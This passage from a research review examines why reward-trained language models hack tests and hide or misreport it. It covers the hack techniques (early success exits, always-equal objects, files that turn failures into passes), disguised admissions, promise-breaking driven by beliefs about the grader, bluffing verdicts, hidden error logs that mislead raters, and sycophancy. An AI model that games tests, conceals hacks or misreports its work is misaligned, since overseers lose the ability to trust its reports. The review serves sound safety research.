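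That seems to conflict with the 97% of cheating episodes in which the coding agents recognized the problem in their reasoning. The kind of task may explain part of the difference. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often reveal an intention to hack when the hack takes several steps of reasoning and exploration, but frequently omit it when the hack is more direct. The coding agents had to work out why a test kept failing, whereas a model can use a hint without that kind of investigation. Recognizing that a test is wrong also differs from admitting to a hack, so the two figures measure different things.

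In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four small models in the setting they tested, hard programming problems with a weak test program. They did this before the main part of the study, which concerns how hacks spread from one coding agent to another. A model could pass by ending the test run early with a success code, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or adding a file that changes failed results to passes. The reward depended on passing the tests and putting the reasoning in the required format, not on what the reasoning said.

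In one set of training runs, the prompt described the three hacks and added one of several instructions about using them. In another set, the models first read invented documents that described the hacks and called them misaligned, and the training prompt did not mention hacking. A judge model then classified each confirmed hack as acknowledged in the reasoning, omitted from it, or disguised there as something legitimate. The table gives the percentage acknowledged.

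| Model | Asked to hack | Hacks described, no instruction | Told not to hack | Told that only misaligned AIs hack | Read documents, prompt silent on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 99% | 98% | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 20% | 4% | 59% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99% | 100% | 89% | 90% | 0% |

The models acknowledged nearly all their hacks when the prompt asked for hacks. When the prompt prohibited hacking, the two Qwen models still learned to hack but almost never acknowledged it. Gemma usually acknowledged its hacks despite the prohibition, but it acknowledged none when it had learned about them from the documents. Disclosure rates can therefore differ greatly between prompts, even for models trained from the same base. The judge's labels are fairly reliable, since a human annotator agreed with 93% of them in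 a sample of 150 hacks by the larger Qwen model.

The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so it did not directly favour hiding a hack, but it could have done so indirectly. A model that has just written "this bypasses the tests, which the instructions forbid" might go on to write honest code, which usually fails on these hard problems. Training would then reinforce attempts in which the reasoning never mentioned the hack. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

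Hu and colleagues tested whether the smaller Qwen model could still identify reward hacks. After training with the prompt that called hacking misaligned, the model disguised 61% of its hacks, often by presenting them as ways to prevent reward hacking. It still identified the same techniques as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions, and it tended to answer correctly when asked about someone else's code. When asked about code it was considering itself, it more often described the technique as preventing reward hacking, and training had strengthened that tendency.

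This is better evidence of knowledge than a report alone, because the factual questions were separate from the coding task. But it doesn't establish that the model misreported its belief about its own code. The model may have known it was hacking and said otherwise, or training may have changed how it classified its own actions while leaving its general knowledge intact. Either would produce the same answers. Hu and colleagues asked only one of the four models these questions.

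### When the model believes that honesty pays

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, varied the reward the agent expects for being honest, which none of these comparisons does. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's output, rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set claimed that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership values completing the task.

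Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. In a version saved late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. In an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

The late version was responding to what it thought the grader rewarded, since a model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. It already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the large change came from documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty. Those documents made it keep its promise far more often.

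This comes closest to testing for strategic misreporting. But Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the reward, without training it on a reward that actually depended on honesty. The task also concerned a promise to a supervisor, so it doesn't show whether the same model would deny having tampered with its own reward.

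## Misspecified objectives that pay for false reports

A misspecified objective can reward a false report more than a true one, even without any tampering. Automatic graders do this when they give no credit for admitting ignorance, and human raters do it when they approve work because they can't see what went wrong.

### Marking answers right or wrong

A grader gives a language model a reward of 1 for a right answer, −*k* for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is *a*, its average reward for answering is *a* − *k*(1 − *a*). This is more than the 0 it gets for "I don't know" when *a* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 0 for *k* = 0, one half for *k* = 1 and three quarters for *k* = 3.

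| Chance of being right | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.10, while an admission of ignorance gets nothing. Training therefore makes "I don't know" rarer on every question where a guess sometimes succeeds. A guess stated without qualification overstates the model's confidence. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trace the confidence threshold for answering to work by Chow (1970) on when a classifier should decline to answer, and credit Kalai and colleagues (2025) with applying the argument to language models.

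Raising *k* discourages wild guesses, but the reports remain coarse. At *k* = 3, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering without qualification whether it is 76% or 99% sure. If it is 70% sure, it does best to say "I don't know", which understates its confidence unless the user has learned that the phrase means "less than 75% sure".

Developers can instead ask for a stated confidence, *x*, with each answer. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Damani and colleagues (2026) add a quadratic score on this number to the reward for correctness. A right answer then receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² and a wrong one receives −*x*². If the model's chance of being right is *a*, its expected reward is *a*² − (*x* − *a*)², which is highest when it states *x* = *a*. A model with a 10% chance of being right can still gain by answering, but only by 0.01 at most on average, and only if it states a confidence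 below 20%. If it claimed certainty, its expected reward would be −0.80.

The combined reward has to include the reward for correctness. With the confidence score alone, a model that is 80% sure of an answer would expect to lose 0.16 by giving it with a stated confidence of 80%, but would lose nothing by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a stated confidence of 0. With the combined reward, an honest model receives *a*² on average, where *a* is the probability that its answer is correct, so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

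### Paying for a verdict that nobody checks

Some graders can confirm one verdict but not its opposite. Suppose the coding agent reviews someone else's function. If it reports a bug, it can attach an input on which the function fails, and a program can run that input to check. Tests can't confirm a report that the function is correct, because the function might still fail on an untested input.

Bottman and Oblomkov study an agent that reports whether a function has a bug. The agent receives *b* for answering "correct", whether or not that is true, *r* for answering "buggy" with a working counterexample, and 0 for answering "buggy" with a counterexample that doesn't work. When the function has a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. The honest answer earns *vr* on average, where *v* is the probability that the agent's counterexample works. The basic prediction is that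 training keeps the agent honest if *vr*/*b* is above 1 and teaches it to bluff if the ratio is below 1.

Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Suppose *v* = 0.735, the starting rate of one of the code models, and *b* and *r* are both 1. If four of eight answers to a buggy function are bluffs and four are honest attempts, the bluffs receive 1 each and the honest attempts average 0.735. The bluffs then have an advantage of about +0.13 and the honest attempts about −0.13, so each step makes bluffing more likely. To reverse this, *r* would have to exceed 1.36.

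Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on two code models, on grade-school mathematics, and on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In the puzzles, "it follows" is the verdict that earns *b* without a valid proof. A run counts as a survival if the model still gives the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant cases at the end, and as a collapse if it does so on at most 20%. The table gives two values of *vr*/*b*. One is the closest to the threshold among the values at which every run collapsed, and the other is the closest among those at which every run survived. They measured *v* before training.

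| Task and starting model | Starting *v* | All runs collapsed | All runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Puzzles, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
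| Mathematics, with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, but some runs below 1 stayed honest. Most entries come from one or two runs, and the models are small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters. The threshold also depends on the version of GRPO. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, and Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this would move the threshold for the two-level puzzles to *r* = *b*.

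The mathematics task uses the marking scheme with a penalty of *k*. Adding *k* to every reward turns it into the same problem, in which "I don't know" gets *k*, a right answer gets 1 + *k* and a wrong answer gets 0. Here the false report is a claim of ignorance. A model that is right 70% of the time and cannot tell easy questions from hard ones gets more reward on average by always saying "I don't know" once the penalty exceeds about 2.3. The trained model kept answering at a penalty of about 3 and almost stopped at about 9.

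An agent can still end up honest if *vr*/*b* starts below 1, because training changes *v*. A checker rewards only counterexamples that work, so the agent gets better at finding them. If *vr*/*b* rises above 1 while the agent still makes honest attempts, honesty recovers. If bluffs replace those attempts first, the agent has no honest attempts left to learn from.

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. It rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the rate the checker would have rewarded the starting model's, so the expected reward was the same at first but the agent gained nothing by improving. On the two-level puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four runs with the lottery collapsed. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs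 survived with the checker and none with the lottery.

Before running the three-level puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, they also recorded a forecast that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs recovered in that time, but they ended at 20% to 47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less under the lottery.

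**The effect of correct programs.** About half the functions in the code task have no bug, so "correct" is the right verdict for them. Training on these functions makes the agent more likely to call buggy ones "correct" too. The fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is therefore *vr*/*b* > 1 + κ, where *v* now gives more weight to cases where the agent's verdict still varies, and κ is the strength of the effect from cases where the unchecked verdict is right. This effect weakens as the agent learns to give the right verdict consistently in those cases, so runs with *vr*/*b* slightly above 1 become less honest at first and recover later.

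At a ratio of 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder called only 26% of buggy functions buggy after ten steps. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct functions from training, the model called 92% of buggy functions buggy, but after 30 steps it also called every correct function buggy.

A reward meant to stop an agent from hiding bugs has a similar effect if it rewards the honest verdict too heavily, because the agent learns to report bugs that aren't there. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called 79% and 78% of correct functions correct after 100 steps, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct.

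The race also suggests training for valid proofs first. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model for the three-level puzzles by rewarding only valid proofs, which raised *v* from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to the rewards under which the original model fails. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs, whereas the original had fallen to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

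### Raters who see only part of the work

When no program can grade the work, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people see only part of what the agent did.

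In one example, an agent installs graphics software by typing commands, and the rater sees only the resulting log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If an installation then fails, the rater sees a clean log and prefers it to one that shows the failure.

A hypothetical example shows when hiding errors raises approval. A working installation is worth 10 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because someone will have to track the error down later. Installations work half the time. If the agent leaves errors visible, the average value is 5, and its average approval is also 5 because the rater can see everything that matters.

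An agent that hides errors always produces a clean log. Suppose the rater thinks that 80% of clean logs come from working installations. The rater then values a clean log at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, so approval rises from 5 to 7, while the true average value falls to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. With these payoffs, hiding errors raises approval whenever the rater thinks that more than two thirds of clean logs come from working installations. A rater who knew that the agent always hid errors would put that share at one half and value a clean log at 2.5.

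Lang and colleagues split the rater's mistakes into overrating and underrating, which gives a simple identity:

average approval = average true value + average overrating − average underrating.

In the example, the rater overrates each hidden failure by 12 and underrates each success by 3. Each outcome happens half the time, so the average rating is 2.5 + 6 − 1.5 = 7, where 2.5 is the true average.

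Deceptive inflation means that, compared with some reference policy, the agent's policy raises both the average overrating and the average approval. Hiding the errors is an example. Overjustification means that the policy lowers the average underrating but also lowers the true value, because the agent gives up too much to make good work visible. Suppose an agent whose installations always work could produce a long, detailed log that proves it. Having to read the log lowers the result's value to the user from 10 to 8, but the log raises the rater's approval from 7 to 8. The agent's report is true, but the agent has given up 2 units of value to gain 1 of approval.

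Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy with the highest approval is not also the best one for the user, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best policy. Approval equals true value plus overrating minus underrating. The policy has less true value than the best policy but at least as much approval, so its overrating minus its underrating must be higher. More comparisons don't solve the problem, because with unlimited data the reward model would learn the rater's mistaken valuation exactly. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan (2024) interviews Emmons, a coauthor of the paper, about both failures.

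The theorem is about the policy that maximizes approval, and it assumes the rater forms expectations in a fixed way. It doesn't show how far ordinary training moves towards that policy, or how wrong real raters are.

### An experiment on human approval and its re-examination

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

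They trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of task, and the other was trained on general preferences collected by a website where users compare chatbots. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check code with a few simple tests.

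The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs the judges accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

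| Task and reward | False positives before | False positives after | Rise in points | Rise in approval, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 6.0 |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 9.4 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 14.3 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read and more often passed every test the judges wrote. One wrong program passed all of its judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the version before training. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

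Wen and colleagues describe their training as standard and the misleading behaviour as unintended. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found major faults, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The reward models for the question task weren't given the passage, so they couldn't identify the right answer. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the best the model could do was guess and argue persuasively.

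Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model and, using the original code, reproduced the rise in reward and the slight fall in accuracy. They then switched to a newer language model that could read the full passage, gave the passage to both this model and the reward model, and asked the language model to reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

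In another run, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance, which confirms that the missing text prevented the model from learning to answer, but it no longer fell as reward rose. Their summary attributes the original fall in accuracy entirely to the missing information. But the fall did not recur in this run, even though the information was still missing, so the older model or the older prompts must have contributed.

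Chandna and colleagues re-examined only part of the original work. They did not repeat the human study, retrain the programming model, or rerun the task-specific reward model, which produced the rise of 24.1 points. They did find that this reward model also lacked the passage. In the programming task, they found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code even if fooling people brought no advantage.

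Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply posted with the forum version of Chandna and colleagues' critique in December 2025. They say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to represent people who have no time to read a long article. They did not prompt or explicitly reward the models they trained to deceive anyone, and they note that popular training software often cuts long inputs. They maintain that the deception was unintended but grant that intention is a matter of degree. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned the missing passages. They add that the earlier experiments it imitated gave judges other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

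It is not disputed that people accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models, so training against a reward computed without access to the facts can make false answers more convincing. A reward model that is not given the passage is an extreme case of a rater who sees only part of the work. The experiment no longer supports the broader claim that standard RLHF has this effect, because the one model retrained with adequate information learned to answer correctly.

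Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed products trained on users' ratings. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter, Fluri and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before safety decisions can rely on them.

### Rewards for agreement and persuasion

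A rater who prefers to hear that they are right rewards sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user whether or not the user is correct. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether such a reward also makes a model worse at judging how likely it is to be right. Qwen3-8B received +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording.

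Calibration changed little after the sycophancy training, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.097 for the original model and 0.103 after the training, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). A control model that Sahoo trained on correct answers had a gap of 0.099. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this tendency weakened the effect of the reward.

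This test measures confidence as the probability that the model assigns to its chosen letter, A to D, not as a number in its reply to a user. The reward for confident wording could therefore have changed how the model's replies express certainty without affecting this measure. The result is some evidence that the reward didn't change the underlying probabilities, but the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest change.

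*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied longer conversations. One model played a speaker with private information and a goal, such as a seller who knows a house's true features and wants a buyer to visit. Another played a trusting listener. A third model estimated the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and the researchers scored how far those beliefs had moved away from the truth. This score had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deception, higher than any of the four alternatives.

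The study compared models before and after instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests and often includes human feedback. Higher scores in the table mean more misled listeners.

| Model | House viewing | Nutrition advice | Charity appeal | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
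| Llama-3.1-70B, before | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The tuned models misled the house buyer more and misled listeners less about nutrition and charity. Abdulhai and colleagues say that tuned models often become more deceptive in bargaining too, but the bargaining scores for these two pairs fell or stayed the same. Because tuning changes many things, including how well a model can play a seller, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding approval.

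In a more direct test from the same paper, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to maximize only its success at getting the buyer to visit. If this objective rewarded misleading the buyer, the score for doing so should have risen, but it went from 0.42 to 0.44, well within the variation between conversations. But success fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Because the model never learned to increase its reward, the experiment provides little evidence about what successful training on sales would do.

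When the reward instead penalized false beliefs in the listener, the score fell to 0.11, which is 77.6% below the ordinary tuned model's 0.49. Task success was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, although Abdulhai and colleagues call this no significant sacrifice.

### Whether the model believes the false report

Training for approval may teach the coding agent to report a lower risk than it believes, or it may lower the belief as well. An agent that still believes the risk is higher might ask for a review if there were no penalty for asking. If its belief has changed too, the error can be found only by comparing its reports with actual faults, not by asking a neutral question or removing the penalty for reviews.

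Measuring the listener's beliefs in the house-viewing conversations doesn't distinguish these cases. But the prompt told the speaker the true features, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for a false description there. In the passage task, Wen and colleagues' model usually had no way to know the answer. When it chose one and invented evidence for it, it may have had no belief about which answer was right. In that case, its clearest misreport was about its confidence and its evidence.

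Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe on the model's activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but theirs did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. The model may have represented its wrong programs as correct. Alternatively, the probe may have detected the wrong property, because it was trained on answers to the question of whether the assistant was helpful.

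The strongest evidence that a model can represent the truth internally while reporting the opposite comes from Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a probe on activations to tell whether a puzzle's conclusion follows, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Given a random pair of puzzles, one whose conclusion follows and one whose conclusion doesn't, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the models' activations still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle after their answers had stopped doing so.

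However, the scores had also shifted. With its original cutoff, the probe classified the conclusion as valid in 55% to 98% of the puzzles where it does not follow, in line with the models' false answers. Bottman and Oblomkov interpret the preserved order as bluffing, but a model whose beliefs had changed would also preserve the order if it had raised its estimate for every conclusion by the same amount.

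The shift may have a simpler explanation. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered these puzzles correctly about 99% of the time, so the probe may have learned to detect a mixture of the truth and the planned answer, the same ambiguity as in Jayabahu's conversations with allies. After the collapse, the planned answer would push the scores past the cutoff, but the scores for the two kinds of puzzle would still differ because of the truth. That would fit a model that knows the conclusion doesn't follow but says that it does. Confirming this would require a decision that rewards the model for acting on the truth, with no reward for the unchecked verdict.

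## Rewarding honest reports, and what the reward must be able to check

An agent that admits to taking a shortcut often loses the reward the shortcut earned. Developers can prevent that loss by scoring the work and the report separately. The reward for the report must then depend on the report's accuracy, so the usefulness of that reward depends on how well someone can check the report.

### A separate reward for the report

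Suppose the coding agent submits its program, the tests run, and the developers set the task reward, *T*, before asking whether the agent edited the tests. They then give a report reward, *A*, of 1 if a grader accepts the answer as accurate and 0 if not, and they leave *T* unchanged whatever the agent answers. An agent that gained a task reward of 10 by tampering keeps the 10 whether it admits or denies the edit. Under the earlier payoffs, with a 20% chance of detection, an admission had to earn at least 8 to beat silence. Here any positive report reward is enough to favor admission, provided the grader accepts a true admission more often than a false denial.

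The training algorithm responds in the same way. For given work, *T* is the same whatever the agent reports, so its effect on the report's tokens averages to 0, as the corruption does in decoupled approval, and on average only *A* affects them. In a finite run, *T* still adds noise, which developers can avoid by training the report's tokens on *A* alone.

They also have a reason not to apply *A* to the program's tokens. If *A* is a quadratic score on the stated risk of a fault, it has the same flaw as a confidence score used without a reward for correctness. Among programs that pass the weak tests, one that the agent knows to be faulty scores higher than a serious attempt that might be faulty.

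This design does not deter tampering, since an agent that tampers and admits it earns 11, while an honest worker earns 7. If the developers cut the task reward of agents that confess, agents again have a reason to stay silent. Dropping those attempts from the training data can have a similar effect, because successful denials are then reinforced and admissions are not. It is safer to use an admission to repair the test before later attempts. An ordinary policy-gradient update counts only the rewards within one attempt, so it does not penalize the admission for rewards that become unavailable afterwards.

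### What the grader can tell apart

Whether the report reward favours honesty depends on how often the grader accepts each answer. The table gives invented acceptance rates for the question "Did you edit the tests?"

| Agent's answer | Agent edited the tests | Agent did not edit them |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 20% |
| No | 70% | 95% |

This grader accepts 70% of false denials, but an agent still earns more reward by reporting truthfully whether it edited the tests. Its incentive depends only on the comparison within each column. If the grader has no evidence about what the agent did, the two columns are identical, and the answer with the higher acceptance rate earns more reward for every agent. If that answer is a confession, innocent agents learn to confess, and if it is a denial, guilty agents learn to deny.

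Admissions of tampering are often easy to support, because the agent can point to the line it changed. Other admissions have no such evidence. For example, the agent might suspect that its function mishandles leap years but not have found a pair of dates that shows it. If a sceptical grader accepted the stated suspicion 50% of the time, but 80% of the time accepted a confident claim that the function was correct, the reward would train the agent to make the confident claim. Raising the report reward from 1 to 10 would make this worse, because it would multiply the false claim's advantage by 10.

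The reward can depend only on the evidence that reaches the grader. A false report therefore earns as much as a true one if it produces the same evidence, and more if its evidence is more convincing. Training a better grader moves this problem to the grader's own training. In prover-verifier games, one model learns to give answers that another model can check, but the verifiers train on ground-truth labels, as Bottman and Oblomkov point out, so someone still has to know the right answers for the training cases.

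The developers can check a random sample of reports instead of all of them. If they investigate a random 10% of programs and give a reward of 10 for each accurate report about those programs, the agent's expected reward is the same as if they investigated every program and gave a reward of 1. Sampling makes the updates noisier. It also requires that the agent be unable to predict which programs the developers will investigate, because otherwise it has a reason to be accurate only about those.

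### What the agent knows and what the grader will believe

Suppose the developers can establish the truth about short programs but not about long ones. They reward accurate reports on the short programs and hope that the honesty carries over. Two kinds of reporter would earn full marks: one that states what the agent knows about the program, and one that predicts what the grader will conclude and states that. Their reports are identical as long as the grader is right, so training with this reward can't favour either. But if a long program has a fault that the agent knows about and the grader would miss, only the first reporter will mention it.

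Adding the long programs to training makes the problem worse. If the grader judges 95 of 100 programs correctly, a reporter that predicts the grader's judgments scores 100, while an honest one scores 95.

Højmark and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in models' behaviour generally. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers used invented documents to change what models believed about the grader. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack rewards then shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred, compared with 33 points for the unmodified model. The results suggest that some kinds of training make a model follow the grader more closely, although the tests did not involve reports on hidden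 facts.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to extract the information a model has about an outcome when the available checks are misleading. It draws on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Xu and Cotra. In its four datasets, a language model reads a description of a situation and learns to predict several measurements of an outcome, such as whether a function passes each of its tests. In a trusted set of simple cases, the measurements always match the truth. In a wider, untrusted set, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the outcome did not occur, and nobody tells the model which cases these are. The task is to turn the model into a classifier that scores real successes above fake ones.

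In one dataset, short Python programs simulate a diamond in a vault, with a robber and a protector who each take several actions. Three checks test the hardness and shine of the vault's contents and whether their printed description mentions a diamond. In a fake success, the robber removes the diamond but all three checks still come out positive, because a rock of equal hardness stays behind and other code has replaced the functions that report the shine and the description. A model presumably has to track what happened to the diamond to predict the checks well, and the researchers hoped to extract that information.

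One method trains a probe only on the trusted cases. Another looks for signs of tampering by training a probe to recognize cases with both positive and negative measurements, since failed tampering often produces this mixture.

Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. On a dataset of stories about an AI system that may deceive an auditor about its profits, the search for signs of tampering worked best but was far from perfect. Some probes trained on the trusted stories ranked fake successes above real ones on the other stories.

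The dataset closest to the coding agent's situation contains functions and their tests. In one example, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first number. It passes both its tests, which add 1 to 1 and 2 to 2. No method beat the simplest baselines on this dataset. The model may not have contained enough information for any method to extract, since even a classifier trained on the true labels performed poorly. Roger and colleagues also made the fake successes by hand or by prompting other models, and they trained no agent to evade the classifiers. A report reward based on such a classifier would push the agent to evade it.

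### A bonus for reporting a flawed test

In some cases the agent can supply the missing proof itself. The online essay *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes letting agents report during training that a test can be cheated. If judges accept the report, the agent receives a higher reward than it would for passing the test, for example 1.1 instead of 1. The agent can earn this bonus without tampering, so the bonus avoids the conflict between rewarding admissions and deterring the conduct admitted.

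The agent has to explain the flaw and demonstrate it with two nearly identical submissions, both of which plainly don't do the task. Only the one that uses the flaw should pass the test. For the function that counts working days, the agent could submit a list of the five correct answers, which passes, and the same list with one answer changed, which fails. A panel of judge models examines the demonstration, and a human expert confirms it before the developers repair or withdraw the test.

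The bonus works only if the judges are reliable. Suppose an honest attempt at the task earns 0.5 on average, an accepted report earns 1.1, and a rejected report earns 0. A false report earns more on average than an honest attempt if the judges accept it more than about 45% of the time. On a hard task where an honest attempt earns only 0.1, the judges need to accept just over 9% of false reports. The agent therefore has the strongest reason to invent flaws in a task's tests when it can't do the task.

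The condition for true reports is stricter. An agent that has found a way to cheat can use it and get a reward of 1. If nobody would detect the cheating, reporting the flaw yields a higher expected reward only when the judges accept more than 1/1.1, or about 91%, of true reports.

Under the essay's own rule, an agent receives no update for an occasional rejected report, rather than a reward of 0, and must do the same task again without the option of reporting. A false report therefore has no penalty, and any chance of acceptance makes it worthwhile. If the judges accept 10% of false reports, reporting falsely and then trying the task if the report is rejected gives an expected reward of 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.56, compared with 0.5 for trying the task straight away. A penalty of about 0.07 for each rejected report would cancel this gain.

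The essay proposes penalties for agents that make false reports too often. It also suggests including some tests that the developers are confident nobody can cheat, so that a report that one of them can be cheated is a warning sign. It would make some tasks especially difficult, which makes sense because false reports are most tempting on difficult tasks. Other tests would contain a known flaw. If an agent passed one of these without reporting the flaw, the developers would investigate and penalize it severely if it had cheated.

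Nobody had tested the proposal when the essay appeared. Its author also acknowledges that an agent rewarded for looking for flaws may become better at exploiting them.

### Training on admitted mistakes

Developers know whether an admission is true when they have planted the mistake themselves. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used planted mistakes to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They made two short conversations from each of 385 school-level questions. In one, the model answers correctly and confirms the answer when the user asks whether it was true. In the other, it answers wrongly and admits this when asked. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, so no reward depended on the admissions.

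The researchers then gave the model four longer tasks, each with instructions to pursue a hidden objective and keep it secret. In one task, the model booked flights for conference visitors but had to use American Airlines every time, even though this cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

The original model always denied having a hidden objective, while the trained model almost always admitted it and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. The trained model's F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of admissions that are true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original. When the instructions also supplied an innocent cover story, the share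 of details recovered stayed the same on three of the four tasks.

Honesty transferred a long way from training on 770 short conversations. But the model was admitting what its instructions told it to do. An admission counted as true whether or not the model had achieved the hidden objective, which it did in 45% to 100% of attempts. The result therefore doesn't measure how often the model discloses misconduct. The training also didn't make the model less likely to carry out the hidden objective.

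Li and colleagues varied the training data to find out what the transfer depended on. In one variation, the conversation already contained a wrong answer, and they trained the model only to admit the mistake. The model then revealed hidden objectives much less often on two tasks, and it gave no details in response to follow-up questions on any task. The transfer seems to depend on admitting mistakes that the model itself tends to make. Reinforcement learning would meet that condition without special effort, because the agent reports on its own work.

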